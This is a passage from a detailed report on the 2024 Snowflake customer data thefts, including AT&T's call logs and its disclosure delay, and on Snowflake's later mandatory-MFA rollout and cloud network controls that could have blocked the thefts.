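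That entry may not reach the one-year record until 03:10, 18 minutes after the download finishes. A program that checked the seven-day record every five minutes could raise an alarm by 02:30, about 22 minutes before the download ends. As at Capital One, stopping the copying in time would probably require an automatic suspension. On the slower connection, the download would run until 06:52, and even the one-year record would give the customer more than three and a half hours to respond.

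The next morning, the customer could see from the logs which table the thief had packed, how many rows it contained, and that Snowflake had received authorization for a download. The query log didn't show whether all 200 gigabytes had arrived, because the GET entry could be marked "success" even if the thief's connection had failed halfway through.

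## How Snowflake's customers found out, April to July 2024

A customer could reconstruct much of a theft from its Snowflake logs, but it needed a reason to search them. AT&T, the American phone company, had a reason on 19 April 2024, when it learned that a thief claimed to have its call logs. Snowflake did not learn of the attacks on its customers until 23 May, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and made its first public statement on 30 May.

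### From the first lead to the last announcement

Mandiant's first lead was a set of stolen records. The firm received intelligence about them in April and later traced them to one organization's Snowflake account, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Such tracing takes time because rows from a database don't usually show which system they came from. Someone has to recognize the data, find the company it belongs to, and work out where that company keeps it, while the thieves can go on copying.

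SiliconANGLE did not name the organization. It could have been AT&T, because thieves began copying its records on 14 April. TechTarget reported that the earliest activity in Mandiant's published timeline was on the same date. But the group was stealing data from many companies that spring, so the match may be a coincidence.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The thefts begin, by the Justice Department's later account |
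| 14 April | Thieves start copying AT&T's records |
| 19 April | AT&T learns of a thief's claim to have its call logs |
| 25 April | The copying of AT&T's records ends |
| 9 May | The Justice Department first agrees that AT&T should delay disclosure |
| 17 May | AT&T reportedly pays for the deletion of the data |
| 20 May | Live Nation, Ticketmaster's owner, identifies unauthorized activity |
| 23 May | Snowflake becomes aware of the attacks |
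| 27 May | Someone offers Ticketmaster data for sale |
| 30 May | Snowflake discloses the attacks |
| 31 May | Live Nation discloses its breach |
| 5 June | The Justice Department agrees to a second delay for AT&T |
| 10 June | Mandiant publishes its findings, with about 165 customers warned |
| 12 July | AT&T discloses its breach |

AT&T learned of its theft 34 days before Snowflake became aware of any thefts. The Justice Department's delay began on 9 May and covered only public disclosure, so it doesn't explain this gap. Investigators may have needed weeks to trace the records to Snowflake. They may also have thought the first case involved only one company's stolen password, since a campaign is hard to recognize from a single victim.

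According to the Justice Department, the thieves advertised stolen data on Telegram and on three crime forums, BreachForums, Exploit.in and XSS.is. An advertisement can alert a company to a theft, but only after the data has been taken, and the seller has an incentive to exaggerate.

### What AT&T lost and when it knew

AT&T gave its dates in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Board Cybersecurity (2024), a website that tracks such filings, reproduces the text. AT&T believed that thieves had copied files from its workspace on an outside company's cloud platform between 14 and 25 April. It said that when it heard of the copying on 19 April, it started its incident response immediately and hired outside experts. By these dates, the copying continued for another six days.

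AT&T did not explain those six days in the filing. It said it had closed off the thieves' point of access, but not when. Perhaps it didn't yet know which of its systems they were in. However, a researcher who goes by Reddington told WIRED that one of the thieves had mentioned Snowflake from the start. According to SecurityWeek, John Binns, an American living in Turkey, contacted Reddington in April and claimed to have taken the call logs of millions of AT&T customers from Snowflake. WIRED reported that Reddington told Mandiant about the claim. If AT&T was also told that Snowflake was involved when it learned of the claim, it could have suspended all its Snowflake users while it looked for the stolen login. This would have interrupted its analysts' work, but it might have saved some of the records. AT&T did not say how much the thieves copied after 19 April.

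The files covered calls and texts from 1 May to 31 October 2022 for nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers, and for customers of other brands that use its network. They also covered 2 January 2023 for a very small number of customers. They showed which numbers a customer had been in contact with, how many times, and the total length of the calls over a day or month. Some records also identified the cell sites involved, which can show roughly where a phone was.

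AT&T (2024) said the data did not include the content of calls or texts, the times of individual calls, Social Security numbers or customers' names. It conceded that people can often find the name behind a phone number with public online tools.

The theft affected about 109 million AT&T customer accounts, according to Shepardson (2024), *AT&T says data from around 109 million US customer accounts illegally downloaded*. The trade publication teiss later reported 50 billion records in its coverage of the criminal charges. That is about 460 records per account, or 2.5 a day over the six months, which is believable if each record summarizes one customer's contact with one number in a day.

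### The reported payment

A hacker from ShinyHunters, a group that sold data stolen from Snowflake's customers, told WIRED that AT&T had paid him in May to delete the call logs. He had first demanded $1 million and settled for about a third of that. He gave reporters a Bitcoin wallet address and a video of himself deleting the data. AT&T declined to comment on the payment, according to The Record's *AT&T reportedly paid ransom for deletion of stolen call logs*.

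Ekwall reports in *AT&T Paid a Hacker $370,000 to Delete Stolen Phone Records* that Chris Janczewski of TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, found a transfer of about 5.72 bitcoin, then worth $373,646. WIRED dated it to 17 May. Janczewski saw no indication of who controlled the wallets, so the transfer alone shows that someone made a payment, but not that AT&T did. The stronger evidence comes from Reddington, who said that Binns had asked him to arrange a "buyback" of the data with AT&T. Reddington confirmed the payment and gave WIRED proof of it. SecurityWeek reports that the money was meant for Binns but went to the ShinyHunters member because Binns had been arrested in Turkey.

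AT&T takes in more than $30 billion in revenue a quarter, so $373,646 was less than two minutes' revenue. The payment could buy only limited assurance, because a video of someone deleting one copy does not rule out others. Reddington said that the two hackers had kept the full database on one cloud server and deleted it, but that they might have sent samples to several people beforehand.

Right after Moucka's arrest at the end of October, his accomplice Cameron Wagenius posted what he claimed were AT&T call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, Krebs on Security reported. If the logs were genuine, some records had survived the deletion.

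### Why AT&T's customers waited 84 days

The SEC requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company can wait longer if the Justice Department determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The FBI told Krebs on Security (2024) that AT&T contacted it before deciding whether its incident was material, and that AT&T, the FBI and the Justice Department discussed a possible delay.

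The department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June. AT&T filed on 12 July, 84 days after its discovery, and the first 20 of those days passed before the department had approved any delay.

The FBI had a stake in the stolen records because its own agents used AT&T phones. In 2020 it had agreed to pay $92 million for FirstNet, an AT&T service, and expected to need 70,000 lines in the first year. A record of repeated contact between an agent's phone and a private number could expose an informant. During the delay, the FBI analysed which of its sources had talked or texted with agents over AT&T phones in the period the files covered, according to a document described by Fortune (2025). A later Fortune (2025) article on the hackers reported that FBI leaders had warned that the theft could expose agents' communications with secret sources.

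This is a good reason for some delay. An informant whom the FBI warned in time could take precautions, while most customers could do little with the news because they couldn't change whom they had called in 2022. But a journalist's source, or someone hiding from a violent partner, also had reason to fear what the records showed and to want to know about the theft. Secrecy protected them only as long as the thieves kept quiet, and by the middle of May the thieves had talked to at least one outsider and taken money for the data. When AT&T finally disclosed the theft, it said it did not believe the data was publicly available.

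### Ticketmaster, Santander and Advance Auto Parts

Live Nation went public much faster. On 31 May, 11 days after discovering the activity, it told the SEC that it had "identified unauthorized activity" on 20 May in an outside company's cloud database, which mainly held data from Ticketmaster, its ticket-selling subsidiary. The filing is collected in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-05-31 Live Nation Entertainment, Inc. Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). Dinsmore's *Ticketmaster Scalped by Data Breach* reports that someone had already put the data up for sale on 27 May for $500,000. Live Nation did not say in the filing when the data was copied.

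The best-known figures for this theft come from the thieves. ShinyHunters claimed to have the personal information of 560 million customers, according to Kim (2024), in *Ticketmaster hack may affect more than 500 million customers*. The group put the size of the database at 1.3 terabytes, according to The Record's *Live Nation confirms Ticketmaster breach after hackers hawk stolen info*. The two figures are at least compatible, since they come to about 2,300 bytes per customer, enough for a name, an address and a few ticket orders. But a database of this kind may list the same person several times, and a seller gains from quoting the number of entries rather than the smaller number of people.

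Advance Auto Parts, an American chain of car-parts shops, lost data on far fewer people, but the data was more useful for identity theft. The company said the thieves had taken full names, Social Security numbers, driver's licences and other government identity numbers. Krebs on Security reported that these belonged to 2.3 million former employees or job applicants. If most of those records included a Social Security number, the theft exposed many times more than the roughly 140,000 stolen from Capital One.

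The Spanish bank Santander also announced a breach of information it kept in Snowflake, according to a U.S. Senate (2024) letter about the AT&T theft. In July, Krebs on Security listed Santander among organizations that had lost millions of customer records, along with the insurers Allstate and State Farm, the department store chain Neiman Marcus and the Los Angeles school district. The list names 11 of the at least 165 customers whose data the thieves compromised, including AT&T.

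### Why no alarm sounded

AT&T said that the theft had affected only its workspace on Snowflake, not its own network, Good Morning America reported. That helps explain why nobody noticed. The call records went straight from Snowflake to servers the thieves had rented, so equipment on AT&T's network had nothing to detect.

The evidence was in Snowflake's records. A customer could schedule a program to search them, or copy them into the system where its security staff monitored everything else. If it did neither, nobody was likely to see the evidence in time.

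The logins also looked normal, because the thieves had the right passwords. Krebs on Security reported that AT&T acknowledged that only a username and password protected the call records. MFA might have stopped the thieves, and it can also warn the account's user. An analyst who gets a prompt at three in the morning to confirm a login knows that someone else has the password. Without MFA, the person whose login the thieves used received no such prompt.

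The age of AT&T's data may have made the theft harder to notice. Most of the records were at least 17 months old when the thieves copied them. Mark Burnett, a security consultant, wrote that the files didn't come from one of the company's main databases, and wondered what use anyone would have had for call logs without names or times. If nobody was using the table, nobody would have noticed an unfamiliar query in its recent history. But an automatic check could easily have caught the theft, because any large export of an unused table would have stood out.

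Snowflake was better placed than any customer to see the whole pattern. A customer might see one analyst's account log in from a VPN address, which could be innocent. Snowflake could compare logins across all its customers, and the same addresses appearing in the accounts of dozens of unrelated companies would have been much harder to explain. Such comparisons would have raised some false alarms, because honest users share commercial VPN addresses with thieves. If Snowflake was already making these comparisons that spring, they did not expose the campaign before 23 May.

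### Whether any customer caught the thieves

No customer is publicly known to have discovered its theft through its own monitoring. Live Nation is the most likely to have done so, because it identified the activity three days before Snowflake knew of the attacks and a week before the advertisement. But it could have been alerted by an internal alarm, a researcher's tip or a message from the thief. Reddington said he had handled negotiations between the hackers and other victims too, so some companies were dealing with the thieves in private.

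The public record is also biased towards failures. Most of the affected companies have not explained how they found out, and a company that blocked the thieves before any data left would have had little to announce. A few may have caught the group during an intrusion without the public learning of it.

### How often outsiders break the news

Learning of a break-in from outside was normal in 2024. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), 57 percent of the organizations whose break-ins the firm investigated that year had first heard from someone else. The share fell to 48 percent in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant also measures dwell time, the number of days an attacker is present before the victim finds out. The full edition of the 2026 report, from Google Cloud, breaks it down by who raised the alarm:

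| Who first told the organization | Share of cases, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 | Median dwell time, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or tools | 43% | 52% | 10 days | 9 days |
| An outsider such as the police or a security firm | 43% | 34% | 26 days | 26 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 5 days | 7 days |
| All cases | 100% | 100% | 11 days | 14 days |

Attackers who tell their victims about a theft usually do so quickly, because most of them want a ransom. AT&T learned of the thief's claim five days after the copying began, which matches the 2024 median for cases in which the attacker told the victim. At Capital One, where Thompson demanded no ransom, 117 days passed between the copying and the tip.

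A short dwell time is therefore not always a sign of good security, because the thief may have finished early and asked for money. Dwell time is also counted only until the victim finds out, so AT&T's five days leave out the six further days of copying. Even the shortest median in the table is far too long to stop bulk theft, which can take only hours.

The improvement in 2025 may not last, since Mandiant's figures have swung before. The share of organizations that learned of a break-in from outsiders was 53 percent in 2019, the year of the Capital One theft, 41 percent in 2020 and 63 percent in 2022. The mix of cases changes from year to year, and the 2024 figures include victims of the Snowflake campaign. Mandiant also sees only the break-ins that organizations hire it to investigate, and a company that catches an intruder within the first hour has less reason to hire it.

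## Snowflake's move to mandatory multi-factor authentication, 2024 to 2026

On 7 June 2024, eight days after disclosing the attacks, Snowflake said it was developing a plan to make customers use stronger protection such as MFA or network policies, especially for privileged accounts. Snowflake took more than two years to put the MFA requirement in place. The final rule is broader than the early description because it covers ordinary users as well as privileged ones, but network policies stayed optional for most logins.

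Until then, an administrator who wanted colleagues to use MFA could only keep reminding them to enrol. iTWire's *Snowflake admins can now make MFA mandatory, thank goodness* (2024), written by a chief information officer who otherwise admired the product, called the arrangement bizarre.

### From reminders to a requirement

On 9 July 2024, Snowflake introduced a setting that let administrators require MFA for a whole account or for individual users. If an administrator did nothing, Snowflake's web interface started prompting users without MFA to set it up. They could dismiss the prompt, but it came back three days later.

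In September Snowflake announced that accounts created from October 2024 would require MFA for human users by default. New and changed passwords also had to be at least 14 characters long, up from eight. This made passwords harder to guess but did not protect them from infostealers, which can copy a password of any length. The MFA default did not apply to existing accounts, including those from which the thieves had just stolen data.

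In December 2024, Snowflake announced the decision that affected existing customers, saying it would block all password-only logins by November 2025. It declined to say how many customers used MFA or still logged in without it, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so outsiders had no baseline for judging the change.

The main steps since July 2024 were:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Administrators can require MFA |
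| October 2024 | New accounts require it from human users by default |
| October 2025 | Existing accounts require it from people who use a password in the web interface, unless an administrator opts out |
| January 2026 | Administrators can no longer opt out |
| May to July 2026 | New human users need MFA in every program, and new service users cannot have passwords |
| August to October 2026 | The same rules apply to all existing users |

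The last two rows show the periods that Snowflake scheduled. It enforces each stage account by account, and notifies customers of their own dates.

### How the deadline moved

Snowflake missed its original deadline by almost a year. It had planned to begin with existing accounts in April 2025, to require MFA from August for all human users who logged in with passwords, and to finish in November. It put the requirement for the web interface into a monthly package of changes, then temporarily withdrew it, according to Snowflake's *Mandatory multi-factor authentication on Snowsight login (Temporarily disabled)*. It later moved the requirement to another package, which it switched on by default in mid-October 2025 and made permanent in January 2026, according to Snowflake's *2025_06 Bundle*.

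People who connected through business intelligence tools (programs such as Tableau and Power BI that turn tables into charts) got more time. In May 2025 Snowflake (2025) said their exemption would end by March 2026. The final date for everyone then became August 2026. In October 2025 Snowflake extended it to October 2026 because customers had complained that the milestones were too complicated, according to Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*.

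Keboola, a data company that runs Snowflake accounts for its customers, planned around these dates. According to its *Snowflake Key-Pair Authentication* (2026), it expected the rules for new users to reach some accounts around 16 June 2026, and it scheduled the last stage for 7 to 14 September on the accounts it operates. It chose September over August so that nothing would break while customers were on holiday.

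If Snowflake kept to its schedule, most accounts stopped accepting a password alone by the end of October 2026. But Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub* describes a tool that lets administrators postpone enforcement. It does not specify how long an extension can last, so some accounts may still accept a password alone in December 2026.

The rule also exempts trial accounts and reader accounts. Customers set up reader accounts so that outside parties can query data shared with them. A stolen password could still be enough to read that data.

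### Programs that log in without a person

A program that loads sales figures every night cannot confirm its login on a phone, so Snowflake has different rules for people and for service users, the identities that programs use. A user of type SERVICE cannot log in with a password and does not need MFA. Snowflake treats a user with no type as a person, so a job that runs under such a user is subject to an MFA request it cannot complete.

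For programs that still depended on passwords, Snowflake created a temporary user type called LEGACY_SERVICE. Administrators could also use it as a loophole, relabeling a person's login as LEGACY_SERVICE to keep its password working. In the second stage, Snowflake stopped administrators from creating LEGACY_SERVICE users or converting other users to that type. In the last stage, it turns the remaining LEGACY_SERVICE users into SERVICE users, which disables their passwords.

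Programs then have to prove their identity another way. A common method is a key pair, in which the program keeps a private key and Snowflake holds the matching public key. When the program logs in, it signs a short message with its private key, and Snowflake checks the signature with the public key. The program never sends the private key, so nobody can intercept it. A thief who copies the key from the program's computer can still use it elsewhere, so Snowflake strongly advises combining key pairs with a network policy.

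In May 2025, Snowflake made programmatic access tokens generally available for programs that can log in only with a username and password. A token is a string that the customer enters in place of the password. By default, it has an expiry date, works only with specified roles, and requires a network policy. Snowflake recommends a separate token for each use, to limit the damage if someone steals one.

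Workload identity federation lets a program log in to Snowflake without storing a long-lived secret that an infostealer could copy. Snowflake instead accepts confirmation of the program's identity from the cloud provider that runs it. But the program's safety then depends on its cloud identity. If a program on an Amazon server logs in to Snowflake with the server's role, someone who obtains that role's credentials, as Thompson did at Capital One, could presumably log in as the program until they expire.

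### The jobs that would break

The main practical objection to Snowflake's plan was that it would stop automated jobs that companies depend on. Keboola's *Action Required* (2026) warned customers that any job still using a password would fail once the last stage reached its account. Customers who had not switched those jobs to another login method would then have to do so while their data flows were down, with no chance to test the change first.

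Some of these jobs are hard to find. Keboola described working setups where its platform used a password internally to write data every day, although no person logged in with it. Keboola said it could not rule out missing a case, because it cannot migrate a dependency it cannot see. Snowflake has the same difficulty with programs its customers run elsewhere.

Customers also depended on the makers of their other software. A Power BI customer posting as Starriver on a Microsoft forum complained in 2025 that a workaround required a separate Power BI licence for each user. In 2026 Bauernfeind of the analytics company Qlik warned its customers that their password-only connections to Snowflake would stop working between August and October. InterWorks' *Snowflake Is Killing Password Logins for Service Accounts* (2026) gave Tableau users a similar warning, but added that the fix was much less painful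 than they might think. InterWorks is a consultancy that was offering a scripted fix, so it had reasons to both alarm and reassure them.

The objection justifies advance notice and good replacements for passwords. It is a much weaker argument for leaving the choice to customers indefinitely, because a thief can log in with the same password that lets a job run unattended. Programs often need access to many tables, so their passwords can expose more data than an analyst's.

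Snowflake was partly responsible for the delay because it set the deadline before all the replacements were ready. When it announced the November 2025 date, programmatic access tokens had not reached a private trial. It then interviewed more than 100 customers, who asked to use the MFA methods their companies had already approved and wanted a solution for programs that accepted only passwords. Snowflake made authenticator apps, passkeys and the new tokens generally available on 30 May 2025, less than six months before its original deadline.

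### The secure-by-design pledge

CISA's secure-by-design campaign is based on the view that software makers should do more of the security work, since they can protect all their customers with one change. By September 2024 Snowflake had signed CISA's voluntary pledge, and it presented the end of password-only logins as part of that commitment. The thefts were probably the stronger motive, because Snowflake was already planning security requirements in early June, before it signed.

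The pledge gave Snowflake a public standard to report against. In June 2025 the company published an overview of its progress in the pledge's seven areas and spoke of "meaningful, measurable improvements". But it had declined to say what share of users could still log in with only a password, a measure that would matter for this type of theft.

Amazon faced a similar choice with its metadata service and left version 1 available for years after releasing the safer version. Snowflake went further and set a date when the old login method would stop working for existing users too. This may have been easier for Snowflake because it controls every login to one service, while Amazon's change affected software on servers that customers manage themselves. After the thefts, Snowflake's customers could also see the danger of the old default much more clearly.

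A careful administrator could have turned on MFA in July 2024, so the requirement mattered most for accounts whose settings nobody had checked. Forgotten jobs are also most likely to fail in those accounts, which means that the accounts that benefit most from mandatory MFA also face some of the worst disruption.

### Leaked passwords and the account scanner

In late 2024, Snowflake also announced that it would monitor the dark web, which people reach through networks such as Tor, and disable any leaked customer password it found there. According to Snowflake's *Leaked password protection*, the company then emails the user and the administrator, and the user has to set a new password. The user can still log in by another method, such as single sign-on. The protection is on by default, and customers cannot turn it off.

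This fits the 2024 thefts well, since the credentials for about four in five of the accounts had already leaked. But Snowflake can disable only the passwords it finds, and some time always passes between when a computer is infected and when the leak is discovered.

The other tool, Trust Center, scans an account's settings for weaknesses, but an administrator still has to act on what it finds. Since July 2024 it has included a free scanner, on by default, that checks for MFA and network policies. A second scanner can find over-privileged identities and users who have not logged in for 90 days. In November 2026 Snowflake began letting customers send the findings automatically to other programs, which helps security staff who rarely open Snowflake.

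Forgotten users matter because a thief can sometimes set up MFA on their accounts. An employee who logs in through single sign-on may still have an old Snowflake password and may never have enrolled in Snowflake's own MFA. Snowflake warns that someone who obtained the password could sign in and enable MFA for themselves. The thief could then provide the second proof that Snowflake would require from then on.

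The same could happen to a contractor's login that nobody has used for years. Snowflake's tool for administrators therefore lists inactive users with unprotected passwords, as well as people who use single sign-on but still have a password. Deleting the password or the user account is the surest remedy.

### Which stolen credentials still work

MFA protects the moment of login. It does much less against a thief who holds proof that a login has already taken place, or who uses an identity that belongs to a program:

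| What the thief has | Use after the last stage |
|---|---|
| Password of a person enrolled in MFA | Not enough without the second proof |
| Password of a person who never enrolled | May work if the thief enrols first |
| Password of a service user | Does not work |
| Private key of a service user | Works until the customer replaces it, from any address a network policy allows |
| Programmatic access token | Works until it expires or the customer cancels it, within its role and network policy |
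| Data from a session that is still open | May work until the session ends |

The first row covers most of what happened in 2024, so mandatory MFA would have made that campaign far harder, though not impossible. Thieves can build a copy of a login page, ask the victim for the password and the current code from an authenticator app, and enter both on the real page within seconds. Passkeys prevent this because the user's device will use each one only on the website it belongs to.

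The last row matters because infostealers copy session data along with passwords. The sessions in a four-year-old infostealer log have long since ended, but a thief who receives the data within minutes may not need a password. MFA thus makes old logs much less valuable but offers less protection from a fresh infection.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

The companies whose data was stolen through Drift, a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft, had no suspicious employee login to block. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and it passes the details to Salesforce, a service in which companies keep customer records. An administrator gives Drift permission once to use the company's Salesforce account. Drift then holds an access token and presents it whenever it connects, so nobody has to log in again.

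In August 2025 thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Krebs on Security reported that the thefts ran from about 8 to 18 August, and that the thieves searched the data for more credentials, including Amazon keys and Snowflake logins. Salesforce data can contain credentials because people paste passwords and keys into support requests, which many companies keep in Salesforce.

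MFA on employees' Salesforce logins did not help, because the stolen tokens belonged to the connection with Drift. It could still limit what the thieves did next, since a Snowflake password found in a support request would not be enough to log in to an account that required a second factor. But in August 2025 Snowflake had not yet switched on the requirement for existing accounts, so such a password may still have worked. Even after the last stage of Snowflake's rollout, a thief could have used a private key or an unexpired token unless a network policy blocked the thief's address.

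### The Anodot thefts of April 2026

Thieves used the same approach against Snowflake's customers in April 2026. This time they took tokens from Anodot, a company whose software monitors its customers' business data for unusual changes. Cardiet (2026) gives the timeline in *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS*. On 4 April Anodot reported widespread failures in its connections to Snowflake and two Amazon services. Three days later the news site BleepingComputer reported that thieves were using stolen Anodot tokens to reach the data of more than a dozen companies. On 11 April ShinyHunters, the group that had sold data from Snowflake's customers in 2024, named the video game company Rockstar Games as a victim and set a deadline of 14 April. Some data leaked after the deadline.

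Snowflake confirmed that it had found unusual activity in a small number of customer accounts and linked it to a third-party integration, according to *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers*, an alert from RH-ISAC, a group through which retail and hospitality companies share threat information. RH-ISAC reported that most of the thefts targeted data in Snowflake, although the tokens also opened other services. Snowflake secured the potentially affected accounts and said that nobody had breached its own systems, according to Teiss' *Data theft attacks hit Snowflake customers following SaaS integrator breach*.

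The clearest confirmation that Anodot was the source came from one of the victims, the video platform Vimeo. It said that someone had accessed its data as a result of the breach at Anodot, according to *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Linked to Anodot Incident, Impacting Some User Data* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. The data was mainly technical information and video titles, with some email addresses. ShinyHunters released more than 106 gigabytes after ransom talks reportedly failed, and about 119,000 users were affected, according to ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Affecting 119,000 Users* (2026).

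There is good evidence that thieves used Anodot's access to steal from Snowflake's customers. It is less certain how much of Vimeo's 106 gigabytes came from Snowflake, because ShinyHunters claimed to have used both Snowflake and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

By April 2026 Snowflake required MFA from people who used passwords in its web interface, but this did not protect the customers connected to Anodot. The last stage would probably not have protected them either, because it stops programs from using passwords, and the reports describe stolen authentication tokens. The public accounts do not specify what kind of tokens these were, or whether the victims had limited the IP addresses from which the tokens could be used.

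More than a dozen companies are known to have been affected, compared with at least 165 in 2024. Mandatory MFA may have led thieves to target suppliers like Anodot, but the two cases are too few to establish that. Supplier tokens would be attractive anyway, because one break-in can give access to many customers' accounts. A customer can reduce the risk by giving each connected service a role that reads only the tables it needs, and by cancelling the service's credentials when it is no longer in use. The customer also depends on the supplier to report a break-in quickly, since a thief may connect with the same credentials the supplier normally uses.

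## Which access and export controls would have stopped the two thefts

Every request to copy data comes from a network address, whether the thief uses a password, a token or a server's temporary credentials. In both thefts, that address was unrelated to the victim. Thompson used Tor and IPredator, and the Snowflake thieves used two VPN services and rented servers. Their requests otherwise looked normal, because the credentials were genuine and had permission to read the data. Most controls that don't check the address would have helped in only one of the thefts, and a few in neither.

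### The three conditions of a data perimeter

AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* sets out three conditions for access. The identity must be trusted, which usually means one of the company's own users or roles. The resource must be trusted, so the bucket must belong to the company. The request must come from an expected network, such as the company's data centres or its virtual private clouds (VPCs), which are separate networks inside Amazon's cloud. Amazon's own services count as trusted when they act for the company.

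A customer can write these conditions in several places. A service control policy limits what identities can do across all of an organization's Amazon accounts. A resource control policy limits who can reach the data in those accounts, and a bucket policy does the same for a single bucket. A private endpoint is a route from a VPC to an Amazon service that avoids the public internet, and it can have its own policy. Between them they cover six cases:

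| Condition | Rule on the company's identities | Rule on the company's data | Rule on its private endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted identity | | Only trusted identities can reach the data | Only trusted identities can use the network |
| Trusted resource | Identities can reach only trusted resources | | Only trusted resources are reachable from the network |
| Expected network | Identities work only from expected networks | The data is reachable only from expected networks | |

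These rules can only restrict access. An identity that meets all three conditions still needs ordinary permission to read a file, so AWS's *Perimeter overview* calls the conditions "necessary (but not sufficient)".

Thompson's requests met two of the three conditions because the firewall's role and the buckets both belonged to Capital One. Only the third condition, on the network, could have stopped her. The same is true of the Snowflake thieves, who used customers' logins to read those customers' tables.

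### The copying of 22 March with a network rule

Suppose Capital One had attached one extra rule to the firewall's role. Amazon must refuse any storage request made with the role's credentials unless the request comes from the bank's own addresses, comes through one of its private endpoints, or comes from an Amazon service working on the role's behalf. With the log entries that Martini described, 22 March would have gone like this:

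1. Thompson gets the role's credentials through the misconfigured firewall. The rule has no effect on this step.
2. She sends the command to list the buckets through Tor. Amazon's software verifies the signature and finds that the role has permission to list buckets. But the Tor address is not the bank's, the request did not come through a private endpoint, and no Amazon service sent it. The software refuses, because in Amazon's system a rule that denies access overrides any permission that grants it.
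3. She runs the sync command from an IPredator address. The software refuses again for the same reasons, and no file leaves.
4. The bank's logs now contain several refusals for a firewall that has little reason ever to be refused, which is a good signal for an alert.

Thompson might have found a way around the rule. William Bengtson explained in *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS* (2018) that an attacker can use an SSRF flaw twice, first to get the credentials and then to make the server itself send requests to Amazon. Those requests would have come from the bank's own network and satisfied the rule. It isn't public whether Capital One's firewall would have relayed requests to storage. If so, Thompson would have needed a relayed request for each file, and nearly 30 gigabytes would have passed through the bank's own server, where staff had a better chance of noticing it.

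The bank could have written such a rule in 2019. In a post quoted by Curated SQL, Netflix recommended "enforcing where API calls are allowed to originate from" (an API call is a request from one program to another). The bank needed the rule on only one role, so it could have avoided the tedious work of adding it to the policies of more than 700 buckets. Resource control policies, which cover every bucket at once, came later, and AWS added them to its guidance on network perimeters in November 2024.

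Under the older form of the rule, the customer had to list its networks by hand, and credentials stolen from one server would still work from any other server in those networks. AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be used from* describes a stricter version that became available in early 2023. Amazon's software now records which VPC and private address each set of server credentials belongs to, and a rule can compare these with the origin of the request so that the credentials work only from the server that received them. The customer has to send every request through a private endpoint, because the rule blocks anything that arrives over the public internet, including the server's own requests.

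### Amazon's alert for credentials used off their server

Companies that don't want to block such requests can get an alert about them from GuardDuty, Amazon's optional threat detection service. GuardDuty has detected the use of server credentials from outside Amazon's network since its launch, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Enhances Detection of EC2 Instance Credential Exfiltration*. Waters (2022) dates the launch to 2017 in *AWS GuardDuty Now Detects EC2 Instance Credential Exfiltration*, so the alert existed well before Thompson's scan.

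GuardDuty's alert for a server's credentials being used outside Amazon's network should have fired on 22 March if Capital One had the service switched on for the account, since neither Tor nor IPredator is part of that network. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* rates this alert as high severity and lists a separate medium-severity alert for commands sent through Tor. The public record does not show whether the bank was using GuardDuty. The OCC criticized how the bank dealt with alerts, so GuardDuty may have produced one that nobody acted on.

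An attacker could avoid the original alert by renting a server from Amazon and using the stolen credentials there. Amazon closed that gap in stages. On 20 January 2022 AWS (2022) announced an alert for credentials used from another customer's account. In October 2024 Amazon extended it to requests that arrive through another account's private endpoint, according to a notice reposted by z0ph (2024). In July 2026 AWS added a similar alert for credentials belonging to other kinds of program, such as those running in containers. For more than four years, a thief who knew how GuardDuty worked could have avoided it by renting one server. Thompson had worked at Amazon and knew its storage service well, but she didn't take this precaution.

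The alert also produces false alarms. Some companies route their servers' traffic through an office or a central network, so legitimate requests arrive from an address that doesn't match the server. Staff sometimes copy a server's credentials to their own computers for testing. If requests keep coming from the same outside address, GuardDuty's model starts to treat them as normal and stops producing the alert. Thompson's IPredator address in April was different from the one she used for the copying in March, so she would probably have set off the alert again.

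Netflix had built its own version before GuardDuty covered all these cases. Bengtson's method reads Amazon's logs and records the first address from which each server uses its credentials. Any later request from a different address raises an alert, with a few exceptions, such as when a server has just received a new address. The company doesn't need an up-to-date inventory of its addresses, which can take more than half an hour to compile in a large cloud system. If the thief uses the credentials first, the alert comes when the real server uses them. At Capital One, Thompson's own requests would have raised the alert, because she listed the buckets from a Tor address and copied them from an IPredator address on the same day.

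The copying may have taken only minutes, so the alert would have saved most of the files only if it also suspended the role. The stolen credentials can take up to six hours to expire, and AWS advises customers to consider shutting down the affected server so that the thief can't collect new ones when they do.

### Network policies and private connections in Snowflake

Snowflake lets users connect from any computer unless an administrator sets a network policy, according to Snowflake's *Controlling network traffic with network policies*. If AT&T had allowed connections only from its own offices and VPN, the logins from Mullvad, Private Internet Access and Alexhost servers would have failed before the thieves could run any commands.

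The policy has a gap at internal stages. Snowflake's *Network rules* explains that a rule listing ordinary internet addresses protects only the Snowflake service by default. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator has to turn on another setting to protect internal stages. This gap would not have helped the thieves in 2024, because they had to log in to the service before they could download from a stage. It is more useful to an insider who starts a session in the office and gives someone outside temporary access to the stage.

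Companies can also reach Snowflake through a private connection, which keeps traffic off the public internet. According to *Network Policies and PrivateLink*, a technical guide, Snowflake still accepts public logins to an account with a private connection unless a network policy excludes them. A customer that had paid for the private connection but not set such a policy would have been as exposed in April 2024 as one without the connection. Customers could have used both by then, since Snowflake's *January 22-23, 2024 — 8.3 Release Notes* (2024) announced network policies that recognize a particular private endpoint, as well as private connections to internal stages on Amazon's cloud.

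### Which export settings would have mattered

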